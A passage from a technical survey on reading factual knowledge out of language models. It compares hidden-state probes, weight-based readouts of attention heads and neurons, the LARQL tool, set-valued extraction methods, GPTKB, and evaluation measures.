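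Limiting the entity lens to a list of capitals seems promising, since the answer typically ranks seventh and some of the words above it are probably not capitals. Rohweder and colleagues didn't try this. The list would be the only indication of which relation is meant, and that is sometimes not enough. A list of cities, for example, doesn't determine whether the lens should return Canberra or Sydney, because both are associated with Australia. When Rohweder and colleagues replaced βWs with the entity lens in the capital map, the map returned seven capitals instead of 12.

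### When only a few answers are possible

An LRE can be faithful even when the entity lens ranks the answer low, which tends to happen for relations with few possible answers. The largest gap was for the gender of a first name, where faithfulness was 29 percentage points above what the lens predicted. Few names are known for their gender, but there are only two possible answers. The gap was 24 points for a landmark's continent and 26 points for a person's university. The university gap is partly because the model often answers just "University", and the LRE counts as faithful when it gives the same word.

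Faithfulness was 38 points below the prediction for fathers, 30 below for mothers and 26 below for chief executives. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, and nearly every subject has a different one. Across all the relations, faithfulness tended to be higher relative to the prediction when more subjects shared an object (correlation 0.60).

None of these studies gave the LRE a candidate list, so the restriction on its answers comes from the relation and from b. An explicit list would restrict them further. If the only options are the continents, even a crude signal about the landmark is often enough to pick the right one, so a high score is weak evidence that the model stored that landmark's location. The father relation has about a thousand different names in the data, so a list would remove filler words but leave most of the competing names.

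The candidate list also has to contain the answer. Gong and colleagues extend the Jacobian lens to names of several tokens by having the model propose candidates, which then compete with every token in the vocabulary. They tested each model on 2,400 prompts. In one, the model has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the readout should find the unstated intermediate step, "black hole". The right name reached the top ten in 23% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. Adding the right name to the candidates raised this range to 80% to 99%. The vocabulary competed in both cases, so most of the failures came from names that the model never proposed.

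### Probes trained on known triples

An LRE involves no training because its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives. A probe learns its matrix from hundreds of known triples. This makes it more powerful, but also gives it more opportunity to learn the facts, or patterns in them, from those triples instead of reading them from the hidden states.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, first studied facts with no patterns to learn. They trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts about 4,096 subjects, with each relation randomly pairing every subject with a different object. They prove that such a model can store the facts by mixing all of a subject's answers into its input embedding and using the rest of the network only to select one. The trained models behaved this way. With 16 relations, or 65,536 facts, embeddings of 128 numbers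 were enough for perfect recall.

They then fitted one linear map per relation from a subject's embedding to its object, and tested it on subjects the map had not seen. It was almost always right if the model was large enough to have memorised the facts. In a control, they froze the subjects' embeddings at random values and trained everything else. Those models could still memorise the facts, given larger embeddings, but the maps did no better than chance on new subjects. Because subjects and objects are paired at random, a map can do better than chance on new subjects only if their embeddings contain the answers. This is the clearest case where testing on held-out subjects rules out the possibility that the map itself supplies the facts. A candidate list would make no difference here, because nearly everything in the toy vocabulary is a possible object.

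In models with 24 to 48 numbers per embedding, too few for all the facts, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers were the same subject's answer under another relation, like giving a country's currency when asked for its capital. With 48 numbers, the right object typically ranked third out of 4,096. A list of candidate answers can't separate the relations in the toy models, because they all share the same objects, but for real countries a list of capitals would exclude the currency. This may be part of why typed querying recovers facts in real models, though Ravfogel and colleagues leave the comparison with real models to future work.

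They fit probes to five pretrained models. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to compile facts about 4,610 well-known entities and to skip any entity with a doubtful entry. The 42 relations include a person's city of birth, occupation and religion, a company's industry, a film's director and a building's architect. Each probe learned to turn the subject's hidden state into the unembedding vector of the first token of the reference answer. They trained each probe on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the other 20% by ranking its output against the whole vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of test facts where the right token came first, averaged over relations, at the best layer.

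| Model | People | Companies | Buildings | Films | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.8 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.5 | 46.8 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.1 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 47.5 |
| Phi-4 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 44.9 | 37.4 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.9 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 55.3 |

These scores measure accuracy against the reference answer, not agreement with the model's own answer. Restricting each probe's predictions to the relation's objects could only raise them. The gain may be modest, because the training targets are all objects of the right type and most wrong answers are probably of that type too, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't break down the errors.

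They repeated the test with three of the models on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata triples and involves no language model. This time they kept only facts for which the model ranked the first token of the right answer in its top three. The probes scored 53% to 55%, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

Testing a probe on held-out subjects rules out less here than in the toy experiment, because real facts have patterns. A probe that has seen enough Italian names can guess that a new person with an Italian name speaks Italian. Ravfogel and colleagues' figures suggest that this happens. For facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right token's rank, where 1 is perfect) reached 0.69 at the best layer, but it was already 0.44 at the input embeddings, before the model had done any computation on the name.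 Accuracy also varies between relations as guessing would predict. On T-REx, the probes on the two Llama models were right about 85% of the time on the languages that a person speaks, but only 30% and 35% of the time on the place of birth, which is much harder to guess from a name. Separating such guesses from stored facts takes controls designed for the purpose, which also apply to readouts of outputs and weights.

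## Reading facts from a model's weights without running it

Unlike hidden states, a model's weights can be examined without running it on any text. The embedding matrix turns each input token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix turns a vector into a score for every output token. If a component between them is also a matrix, multiplying the three gives a table with a row for every input token and a column for every output token. A high score for "Paris" in the row for "France" would then be a fact read from the weights alone.

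### Multiplying out an attention head

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, built such tables for attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 of them. Each head uses one matrix to choose which tokens to read and another, W, to turn what it reads into an output. The method uses only W:

M = E W U

E holds the token embeddings and U holds the unembedding vectors. Multiplying the embedding of "France" by W and taking the dot product with the unembedding vector for "Paris" gives the entry for (France, Paris). For most models, Elhelo and Geva first passed the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward layer.

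Here are three rows and six columns of an invented M:

| | Paris | Cairo | Nairobi | French | Africa | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Egypt | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

To test a head for one relation, take a list of known pairs (s, o) and count how often the object is among the k highest-scoring tokens in the subject's row:

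relation score = (number of pairs with o in the top k of row s) / (number of pairs)

With k = 1, only Cairo counts, so the score is 1/3. With k = 2, Paris also counts and the score is 2/3. Nairobi ranks third in its row, so it counts only when k is at least 3.

Elhelo and Geva scored every head in six models on 20 relations covering facts, grammar and translation. They set k to 10 for most relations, and to 25 for the two Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. They also looked for heads that suppress the right object by applying the same test to the lowest scores in each row.

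| Model | Relation | Pairs | Heads promoting the object | Heads suppressing it | Best head's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | capital | 32 | 31 | 5 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | capital | 45 | 5 | 1 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | capital | 45 | 26 | 10 | 87 |
| Pythia 12B | language | 37 | 30 | 11 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | language | 51 | 5 | 3 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | language | 51 | 28 | 9 | 67 |

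In Pythia 12B, one attention head ranks 31 of 32 capitals among the top ten of about 50,000 tokens, which chance can't explain. But this head was chosen from many because it did best on known country–capital pairs, so the result doesn't yet provide a way to find a missing fact. That would require choosing the head using some countries and then reading its rows for others.

The method can also start from a head instead of a relation. Elhelo and Geva found the tokens that W amplifies most, listed the top outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern, such as extending a period of time (day to month, month to year), for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In a human check, it was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

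### Checking the scores against a running model

A weight-based score is only useful if the head behaves the same way when the model runs. To test this, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts like "This is a document about England", decoded each head's output at the country's token, and recomputed the relation score from those outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores correlated at 0.85 across all heads for capitals. For languages, the correlation was 0.76 when the head could read only the country's token and 0.62 when it could read the whole prompt. For a word's last letter, letting the head read the whole prompt lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.36. Some heads evidently behave differently in different contexts, which a score computed without a prompt can't capture.

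Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads with the highest scores for capitals from Pythia 12B, up to 150 heads if necessary. The model's accuracy at completing "The capital of ___ is" fell from 97% of countries to 0%. They used two controls. Removing equally many other heads at random left accuracy at 95%, and removing the capital heads hardly changed accuracy on other relations (89% before, 90% after). The effect was often smaller in the Llama models, though still larger than in both controls for 9 of 11 relations.

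The 15% threshold looks low, and a meaningless matrix might pass it by accident because tokens for related words tend to have similar vectors. As another control, Elhelo and Geva replaced every head's W with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the real matrices in that layer. No random matrices passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 XL, 5 passed, compared with 250 real heads.

These checks show that the heads help produce the capitals, but not that the heads store them. M includes the embeddings, so the vector for "France" could already contain the fact, with W only selecting it. Ravfogel and colleagues later trained toy transformers that stored their facts this way, which makes this a serious possibility. Which part holds the fact may not matter for extraction, but it does matter for editing the fact or calling the head a store of capitals.

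### Feed-forward neurons

Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes every token's vector separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron has an input vector g and an output vector d. In the simplest version, for a hidden state h:

activation = f(g · h)

output of the layer = Σ activation × d, summing over its neurons

The function f keeps large positive values and removes most of the rest, so a neuron contributes when h points in roughly the same direction as g. Geva and colleagues therefore described these layers as key-value memories in 2021, with g as the key and d as the value. Multiplying d by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron promotes, and multiplying g by the embedding of "France" estimates whether that word activates it. A neuron that responds to "France" and promotes "Paris" appears to store a fact linking the two.

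It is only part of an entry, though, because the relation can't be read from the two vectors. A link between "France" and "Paris" could mean that Paris is the country's capital, its largest city or the home of its government. For an attention head, the list of test pairs supplies the relation, but for a neuron it has to come from another source.

### LARQL

*LARQL*, a program that Chris Hay released in 2026, reorganises a model's weights into a searchable index and lets people query it in a language similar to SQL, the standard language for databases. It calls neurons features, and Google's Gemma 3 4B has about 348,000 of them. In the README's example, the command to describe France returns:

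| Relation | Object | Strength | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | Paris | 1436.9 | 27 |
| language | French | 35.2 | 24 |
| continent | Europe | 14.4 | 25 |
| borders | Spain | 13.3 | 18 |

The object comes from the neuron's output vector. The index has two files for relation names, one of "discovered relation types" and one of "probe-confirmed labels", and all four entries above are marked "probe". The README doesn't explain what the probe is or what a neuron must do to pass it. Divinci-AI, a company that built an index for a newer Google model, gives more detail about the first file. According to its *Gemma 4 e2b — LarQL Vindex v0.2*, the software groups neurons by their input vectors, using a standard clustering method, and matches relations against Wikidata. So a relation name can be an inference about a group of neurons instead of a measurement of one.

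*LLMs Are Databases* (2026), a set of notes on a video that Hay published in April, reports confirmed labels for 1,785 of 348,000 features, or about 0.5%.

Most of the tests in the README check the software. Hundreds cover the query language and the storage format, and another compares LARQL's predictions on ordinary text with those of two established programs. After Hay fixed some loading errors, the results differed by less than 0.01%. So LARQL runs the models correctly, but none of these tests measures how often a relation label is right.

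The README also includes an editing test, which inserts the invented fact that the capital of Atlantis is Poseidon, saves the changed weights, and asks for the capital in a fresh session. The top token is "Pose", at 56.9%. For the capital of France it is still "Paris", at 67.3%. In another README example, where the only inserted fact is about where a person lives, "Paris" gets 97.9%, so the Atlantis edit may have weakened a fact it wasn't meant to change. The test is good evidence that someone can write a fact into the feed-forward weights, but it doesn't show that training stored the model's own facts the same way, one to a neuron.

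### Is the model a database?

The README opens with the claim "The model IS the database", which Hay means literally, according to *LLMs Are Databases*. In his view, the feed-forward layers are a graph with entities as nodes and features as edges, and the usual matrix is "just an inefficient way of encoding it". Training created the relations without anyone supplying a schema, and users can list, insert and save facts as they would in any database.

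Unlike a database lookup, a neuron doesn't return the same stored value wherever the query comes from. Hay acknowledges that "One feature can't tell you what the capital of France is." He attributes the answer to features in all 34 layers, weighted by attention. His notes describe a feature in layer 26 that responds to Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain. If that feature promotes one city, it promotes it for all four countries, and something else has to correct the error.

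LARQL's own trace of "The capital of France is" shows how widely the work is spread. It splits each layer's contribution to the score of "Paris" between attention and the feed-forward part:

| Layer | Rank of "Paris" | Probability | From attention | From feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 50 | 0.002 | +22.2 | +34.4 |
| 23 | 10 | 0.024 | −16.9 | +55.9 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.714 | +105.7 | +24.4 |
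| 25 | 1 | 0.997 | +4.3 | +94.4 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.999 | +83.1 | +18.7 |

Attention supplies 198 of the 426 points over these five layers, and most of the jump at layer 24, where "Paris" moves into first place. The entry that LARQL lists for the capital is a neuron in layer 27. "Paris" already ranked first by then, so that neuron can't be what produced the answer for this prompt. It may just strengthen the top-ranked word.

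Gemma's feed-forward layers also multiply f(g · h) by a second score, which comes from another matrix and can be negative. When it is negative, a neuron whose input vector matches "France" might make "Paris" less likely. LARQL computes the second score when it runs the model, but its browsing mode searches the input vectors without running the model.

Names longer than one token also cause trouble, because an output vector scores single tokens. This is why the edited model's answer above is "Pose" and not "Poseidon". Elhelo and Geva dropped every pair in which either name was longer than one token, so their test has only 32 capitals for Pythia. When they later tried countries with longer names, the correlation with the running model was about as high as before or higher in 53 of 64 comparisons. That helps with long subjects, but objects like "New Delhi" still have no column in M.

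### Chance matches in a wide search

With 348,000 neurons to search, some will appear to hold a fact by luck. Suppose that every output vector pointed in a random direction and that every token in Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 was equally likely to come out on top. The expected number of neurons with "Paris" among their ten highest tokens would be

348,160 × 10 / 262,144 ≈ 13

If the neuron must also be among the 1% in its layer that respond most strongly to "France", 0.13 neurons remain on average, so the chance of finding at least one is about one in eight. Repeating the search for all 193 members of the United Nations would produce a "capital" neuron for about 24 countries, even though the weights contain no facts. Someone who accepts any true statement about France, such as one about a language, a neighbour or a river, will find many more matches.

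The random search has to be as large as the real one and use the same rules for success. Comparing the best neuron with only a thousand random vectors wouldn't reveal the problem, because so small a sample would almost never put "Paris" first. Elhelo and Geva met this condition by drawing one random matrix for every head. Their test is also harder to pass by luck, because a head has to get at least 15% of a list right, or seven of 45 capitals, while a neuron can look convincing with one. A confirmed label in LARQL would be stronger evidence if the probe required the same neuron to work for several subjects.

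A test published by Divinci-AI shows that a deletion proves little. The company deleted a feature that its index listed under "Paris" and "capital", then confirmed that the feature no longer appeared in the listing. The feature's object was the Korean word for Seoul, probably because the company decoded the outputs with another model's vocabulary when the right one wasn't available. The company warns that the labels are only approximate. The test would have passed with any object, because it checks only that a deleted entry has disappeared.

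### Adding a candidate list

Elhelo and Geva rank each object against the whole vocabulary. A restricted readout would keep only the columns of M for candidate objects. In the invented matrix, limiting the candidates to the three capitals removes "French", so "Paris" ranks first for France. It also removes "Africa" from Kenya's row, but "Cairo" still scores higher than "Nairobi", so the answer for Kenya is still wrong.

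Using a list of candidates raises the score expected by chance. With 45 candidates and k still at 25, as for the Llama models, a random row contains the right capital 56% of the time. Even k = 10 gives 22%, so a random matrix would typically pass the 15% threshold. With k = 1 the chance falls to about 2%, which makes the list useful again, provided that the random matrices are tested with the same list.

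Choosing from a candidate list makes chance matches much more common for single neurons. Every output vector gives some capital the highest score, so if each neuron were matched to its highest-scoring capital out of 193, about 1,800 neurons would match Paris by chance. A list would make more sense after adding up the contributions of all the heads and neurons, but those depend on the hidden states, which can't be computed without running the model. A list can remove entries of the wrong type from an index like LARQL's, such as a filler word under "capital", but it would not have removed Seoul, which is a capital.

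## Relations with several correct answers, and cells that should stay empty

Most of the readouts described so far return the single best object for each cell, whether they use output scores, hidden states or weights. This works for the capital of a real country, but it fails when a cell has several correct answers or none.

Switzerland has four official languages: German, French, Italian and Romansh. A readout that returns the highest-scoring language can find at most one of them. If it returns German, precision at 1 counts the whole cell as correct, so the score doesn't show that three triples are missing.

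The opposite problem appears when no answer is correct. Suppose we complete "The capital of Veldonia is", where Veldonia is an invented country, by choosing from a list of capitals. Some capital always scores highest, so the readout has to return one. An unrestricted readout might return "a", which anyone building the table could discard because it isn't a city. Choosing from the list instead produces a false triple that looks like all the others. The guarantee that a list never loses a fact doesn't help here, because it assumes that a correct object exists.

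Many cells in real tables should stay empty. New Zealand has no land borders, and a living person has no city of death. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (Albert Einstein, hasCapital), where the relation doesn't apply to the subject at all.

### Ranking candidates, then choosing how many to keep

Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, split the problem into two steps, which they call rank-then-select. The first step ranks the candidates by score, as before, and the second applies a rule that decides how many to keep. The top-k rule keeps a fixed number, and the threshold rule keeps every candidate with a probability of at least x. The cumulative rule keeps candidates from the top of the ranking down while the sum of their probabilities stays at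 or below x. Singhania and colleagues set k or x separately for each relation, using subjects whose answers they already know.

Here are invented probabilities for two countries:

| Rank | Switzerland | France |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | German 0.38 | French 0.93 |
| 2 | French 0.27 | English 0.03 |
| 3 | Italian 0.13 | Breton 0.01 |
| 4 | English 0.09 | German 0.01 |
| 5 | Romansh 0.05 | Spanish 0.01 |

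F1 combines precision (the share of returned objects that are right) and recall (the share of right objects returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Rule | Country | Returned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | Switzerland | German, French | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Top 2 | France | French, English | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| At least 0.10 | Switzerland | German, French, Italian | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
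| At least 0.10 | France | French | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top-2 rule returns too few languages for Switzerland and too many for France. The threshold adapts to each country but still misses Romansh. No cutoff can get Switzerland entirely right, because English ranks above Romansh. Keeping five languages gives the best possible F1, 0.89, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.00. Singhania and colleagues call this value the max-F1 and use it to judge the ranking separately from the rule.

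A weakness of the cumulative rule is that it becomes more likely to leave a cell empty as the model becomes more confident in one answer. With x = 0.80, it returns German, French and Italian for Switzerland (0.78 in total) but nothing for France, because French alone exceeds the limit.

A threshold also limits how many objects a cell can have. The candidates' probabilities add up to at most one, so no more than 1/x candidates can reach a threshold of x. For official languages, the thresholds that Singhania and colleagues learned averaged 0.22, and a threshold of 0.22 lets through at most four languages.

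### What the rules achieved with BERT

Singhania and colleagues tested seven relations from LAMA, with about 200 subjects each. They took BERT-large's 500 most probable tokens for each prompt and removed stopwords and objects of the wrong type, which left about 120 candidates on average. They also tried prompting BERT a second time, either for the number of objects ("Italy borders a total of ___ countries") or for a yes or no on each candidate.

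| Selection rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | 54.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| Threshold | 57.9 | 59.2 | 47.4 |
| Ask for the number | 27.7 | 59.5 | 35.1 |
| Cumulative | 43.8 | 51.1 | 34.4 |
| Ask about each candidate | 9.1 | 45.3 | 8.0 |

The paper's abstract attributes the 49.5% score to the threshold, but the results table lists it under the top-k rule. The threshold reached 51.3% with a different set of prompts, so the choice between the two rules mattered less than the prompts' wording. Asking BERT about its own candidates helped little. It almost always predicted more than ten objects, although the true average was below ten, and for most relations its output was yes for nearly every candidate.

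The ranking limited performance more than the selection rule did. Even with the ideal cut-off for every subject, F1 would have been only 61.3% (the max-F1). About 28% of the right objects weren't among the candidates, and another 27% ranked below the ideal cut-off.

Official languages had the highest score, with an F1 of 80.1% under the top-k rule. But the tuned k for this relation was 1, so the readout returned one language per country, just like the readouts that rank-then-select was supposed to improve on. It did well because most countries in the data have few official languages. Singhania and colleagues print some of the rankings behind the score:

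| Country | Highest-ranked languages | Number in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | English 0.70, Malay 0.18, Chinese 0.03, Tamil 0.03 | 4 |
| Algeria | French 0.47, Arabic 0.40, Spanish 0.04, English 0.03 | 2 |
| South Africa | English 0.90, Dutch 0.03, French 0.03, Portuguese 0.02 | 11 |

The model ranks Singapore's four official languages first, but a threshold of 0.22 keeps only English, for an F1 of 0.40. A threshold just below 0.03 would keep all four. For South Africa, that lower threshold would wrongly add Dutch and French, and English is the only official language among the seven top candidates the paper lists. For Algeria, the 0.22 threshold returns Arabic and French, although French isn't an official language there.

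These results are now mainly of historical interest. Rank-then-select also doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes out a list because, as Singhania and colleagues point out, each item changes the probabilities of the items after it. If the model has already written "German, French", the probability of "Italian" depends on those words and isn't comparable with the probability of "German" at the start.

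### Asking for the complete set

The yearly LM-KBC contest, which this year's AKBC task continues, has required complete sets of objects since 2022. Albert-Roulhac's (2026) master's thesis, *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*, describes how its rules changed. The first contest had a track limited to BERT. The 2024 contest allowed models of up to 10 billion parameters and let them consult outside text. The 2025 contest banned outside text and fine-tuning and required everyone to use the same model, Qwen3-8B, so the results depended on how well each team could extract what the model had stored. It also required exact names, so "USA" counted as wrong for "United States of America".

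Albert-Roulhac's own system, ReWiSe, won in 2025. It shows the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning for the relation, generates 20 answers to each question, and combines them object by object, using a rule chosen for each relation on validation data. The number of answers that contain an object can then serve as its score, which avoids comparing probabilities from different positions in a list. Someone still has to choose a cutoff, such as whether an object that appears in 6 of 20 answers belongs in the table.

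Bui and colleagues' REAP, the 2026 entry that reached 0.62, instead splits one question into several. For land borders, its prompt has the model go through a country's eastern, western, southern and northern boundaries. For awards, which can have hundreds of winners, it runs one general prompt, four that each cover a period, and one for less prominent or non-Western winners. When REAP used a single pass per question, F1 on awards fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on the validation data. That relation has only ten awards, so the exact figures mean little.

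The organisers' baseline scored 0.30 on the same 2026 test with a 9-billion-parameter model. REAP's 0.95 on land borders is far above 58.5%, the best result of Singhania and colleagues' threshold rule with BERT. The two tests differ, because the 2023 reference evidently counts sea borders, giving three neighbours for Palau, an island country. This probably explains only part of the gap, since the model and the prompting both improved. Prompting has a large effect, as REAP's validation score on borders dropped from 0.98 to 0.27 without step-by-step reasoning.

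### Leaving a cell empty

The simplest way to decide which cells to leave empty is to set a threshold for the best score. The threshold has to apply to the original probabilities, because renormalising can raise a weak answer above it. If the model gives all capitals a total probability of 0.02 after "The capital of Veldonia is", with Vienna at 0.004, renormalising raises Vienna to 0.2.

But filler words can also lower the probability of a small, real country's correct capital to 0.004. A threshold that empties Veldonia's cell would also empty that country's, which undoes the benefit of the candidate list. A separate threshold for each relation doesn't solve this, because both countries are in the same column and would share a threshold.

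Another option is to let the model answer "none". Adding that word to the candidate list is unlikely to work well with a plain next-word predictor, since people rarely write "The capital of Veldonia is none", and the score would depend on the wording. With models trained to follow instructions, the prompt can explain when to answer "none". The baseline prompt in the 2025 contest included an instruction to type "None" if there were no answers, along with five solved examples.

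REAP decides whether a cell should be empty in a separate step, the "empty-set gate". Before naming a city of death, the model has to output whether the person is alive. Before naming a stock exchange, it checks whether the company is private, a nonprofit or a subsidiary without its own listing. Removing the gate lowered the validation score from 0.65 to 0.57. F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 on cities of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 on stock exchanges, and these two relations account for about 0.07 of the 0.08 drop in the overall score.

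However, an empty answer from REAP can mean either that the person is alive or that the model doesn't know where they died, because the prompt instructs the model to return nothing in both cases. The contest's reference data has the same ambiguity, since it leaves the cell empty both for living people and for dead people whose city of death is unknown.

The contest's scoring doesn't reward a model for leaving a cell empty when it doesn't know the answer either. Under the rules Albert-Roulhac gives, an empty answer has a precision of 1 and an empty reference gives a recall of 1, so the F1 is 1 if both are empty and 0 if only one is. Leaving out a city of death that exists therefore scores the same as naming the wrong city. Suppose that the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right and that there is a 20% chance that the cell should be empty. Guessing scores 0.30 on average and abstaining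 scores 0.20, so guessing is the better strategy for the contest, but a guess that is wrong 70% of the time is unsuitable for a database.

### Coverage against precision

Veseli and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and recall, which matters for a database. They sorted BERT's predictions for a relation by probability, went down the list until precision fell below 90%, and recorded the recall at that point. For example, if a relation has 100 facts and the 40 most confident predictions include 36 correct ones, precision is 90% and recall is 36%. Accepting all 100 predictions might raise recall to 60%, but it would lower precision to 60%.

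They did this on LAMA and on WD-Known, a random sample of about 4 million Wikidata facts covering the same 41 relations. LAMA includes only subjects that have a Wikipedia page.

| Relation | Recall at 90% precision, LAMA | Recall at 90% precision, WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Official language | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Capital | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Headquarters | 0.52 | 0.04 |
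| Producer | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Recall held up for languages but fell sharply for almost everything else, partly because the subjects are obscure and partly because about 47% of the facts in WD-Known have objects of several tokens, which LAMA leaves out.

Veseli and colleagues then predicted facts missing from Wikidata and had people check them. They estimate that BERT could expand Wikidata's native-language facts from 260,000 to 5.8 million at a precision of 82%. At that precision, about a million of the roughly 5.5 million new facts would be wrong, nearly four times the number of facts Wikidata started with. For citizenship, they estimate growth from 4.2 million to 5.3 million facts at 90% precision, or about 110,000 errors. They report that YAGO's makers validated its accuracy at above 95%, and that Google didn't put its Knowledge Vault into production partly because it fell short of 99%.

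### Extraction without a list

Unlike the methods above, GPTKB starts without known rows or columns. It asks a model for every fact it can give about one entity, then does the same for each entity named in the answers, and so on. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) describes the first version, which used GPT-4o-mini and began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities for $3,500 before its makers stopped it ten steps from Bush.

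That version treated each string as a separate entity. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, rebuilt it to combine different names for the same thing and separate different things that share a name. GPT-5.1 supplies the triples, and the smaller GPT-5-mini classifies each object as an entity or a plain value such as a date. For an entity, the program retrieves the names and descriptions of the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini then picks one of them, "None of the above" or "Unsure". If the entity is new, GPT-5.1 writes a description, and a second check compares it with the descriptions of existing entities that have exactly the same name. This keeps the city of Munich separate from the film *Munich*.

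The result has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. It took 70 days and cost $6,992 in model fees, or about 0.02 cents per triple. Merging reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, and the United States alone has 128 names. Merging has a large effect on relations with several objects. When Hu and colleagues used strings as entities, the Eurozone had 365 listed members. After merging, it has 30. The correct number is 21, and the excess is partly because the new version sometimes lists a country and its government separately.

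People judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples true and 2.0% false. A language model with web search judged 92.8% of 1,000 true. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the project's website, reports that the language model's figure fell to 80.0% when it wasn't given the description of the subject, since a true statement about a film can look false if the film's name suggests a city. These figures measure precision. There is no recall figure because nobody has a complete list of the facts GPT-5.1 has learned.

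### Does the process end, and does it give the same table twice?

Giordano and Razniewski tested the method on three small topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German companies. The prompt includes an instruction to return an empty list for an unknown subject. A run continues as long as the answers contain new entities, so whether it ends depends largely on this instruction.

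Every run with GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts ended. Runs with Italian, German and French prompts didn't end within 96 hours, and neither did runs of Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 or Teuken with English prompts. The Italian run kept producing variants such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Teuken repeatedly added the syllable "mu" to a king's name, and each longer name counted as a new entity.

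Repeated runs produced tables of similar size but different contents. Ten runs on Babylon averaged 1,670 entities, with a standard deviation of about 200. Any two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33, meaning that a third of the entities found in either run appeared in both. For two runs of equal size, that is about half of each run's entities. Counting near-identical names as matches raised the share only to 58%. For Hammurabi, the number of triples ranged from 14 to 40, and the largest set included every triple in the smallest. The Celestial Bull had seven triples in two of the runs and none in the other eight.

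The choice of starting entity and the amount of randomness in the model's output hardly changed these figures, but the language did. Runs in different languages matched on only 28% of entities after translation into English. Well-known entities recurred more reliably, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.51 for the most popular quarter and 0.22 for entities that aren't in Wikidata.

Keeping only the entities that appeared in each of three runs raised the match between such combined tables to 75%, but shrank them to between 564 and 689 entities, about 38% of a single run. As with a stricter threshold, the table becomes more dependable but less complete. Giordano and Razniewski didn't check whether the triples were true, so the combined tables are more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

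### What each approach can find

| Approach | Switzerland's languages | Capital of an invented country | An object on no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate from a list | One | Always a false answer | Never |
| Rank-then-select | All that rank above the cut-off | Empty if every score is low enough | Never |
| Model writes the set | All that the model writes | Empty if the model abstains | Possible |
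| GPTKB | All that the model writes | No row unless the name comes up | Possible |

Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 of GPTKB's entities and couldn't find 36.8% of them in Wikidata. They confirmed about nine in ten of the missing entities on the web, but a candidate list built from Wikidata can't include any of them.

Scoring a list of candidates gives every cell a score, so a right answer in second place is still visible. When GPTKB has no triple for a fact, the model may not know it, may have left it out of that answer, or may never have received a question about the subject. The Celestial Bull was missing from eight of ten runs with GPT-4.1-mini, which alone would suggest that the model knew nothing about it, but the other two runs included it.

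## Testing whether the recovered facts are right and not guessed

After a readout fills a relation-object table, someone has to check the cells against reference facts. The resulting score can be too high because some right answers are guesses, and too low because the reference data or the prompt is flawed. In published tests, both errors are large enough to change which prompt looks best.

### From ranks to a score

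Most scores are computed from the rank the readout gives the right object. Suppose the right capital ranks 1st, 1st, 2nd, 5th and 30th for five countries.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 1 | Share of facts whose right object ranks first | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Hits at 5 | Share of facts whose right object is in the top five | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Average of 1/rank | 0.55 |
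| Mean rank | Average of the ranks | 7.8 |

Petroni and colleagues call hits at k "precision at k," and Semenov and Sennrich call it "recall at n." One badly missed fact distorts the mean rank much more than the mean reciprocal rank. A fact whose correct answer ranks 30th, for example, can account for most of the mean rank but adds almost nothing to the mean reciprocal rank.

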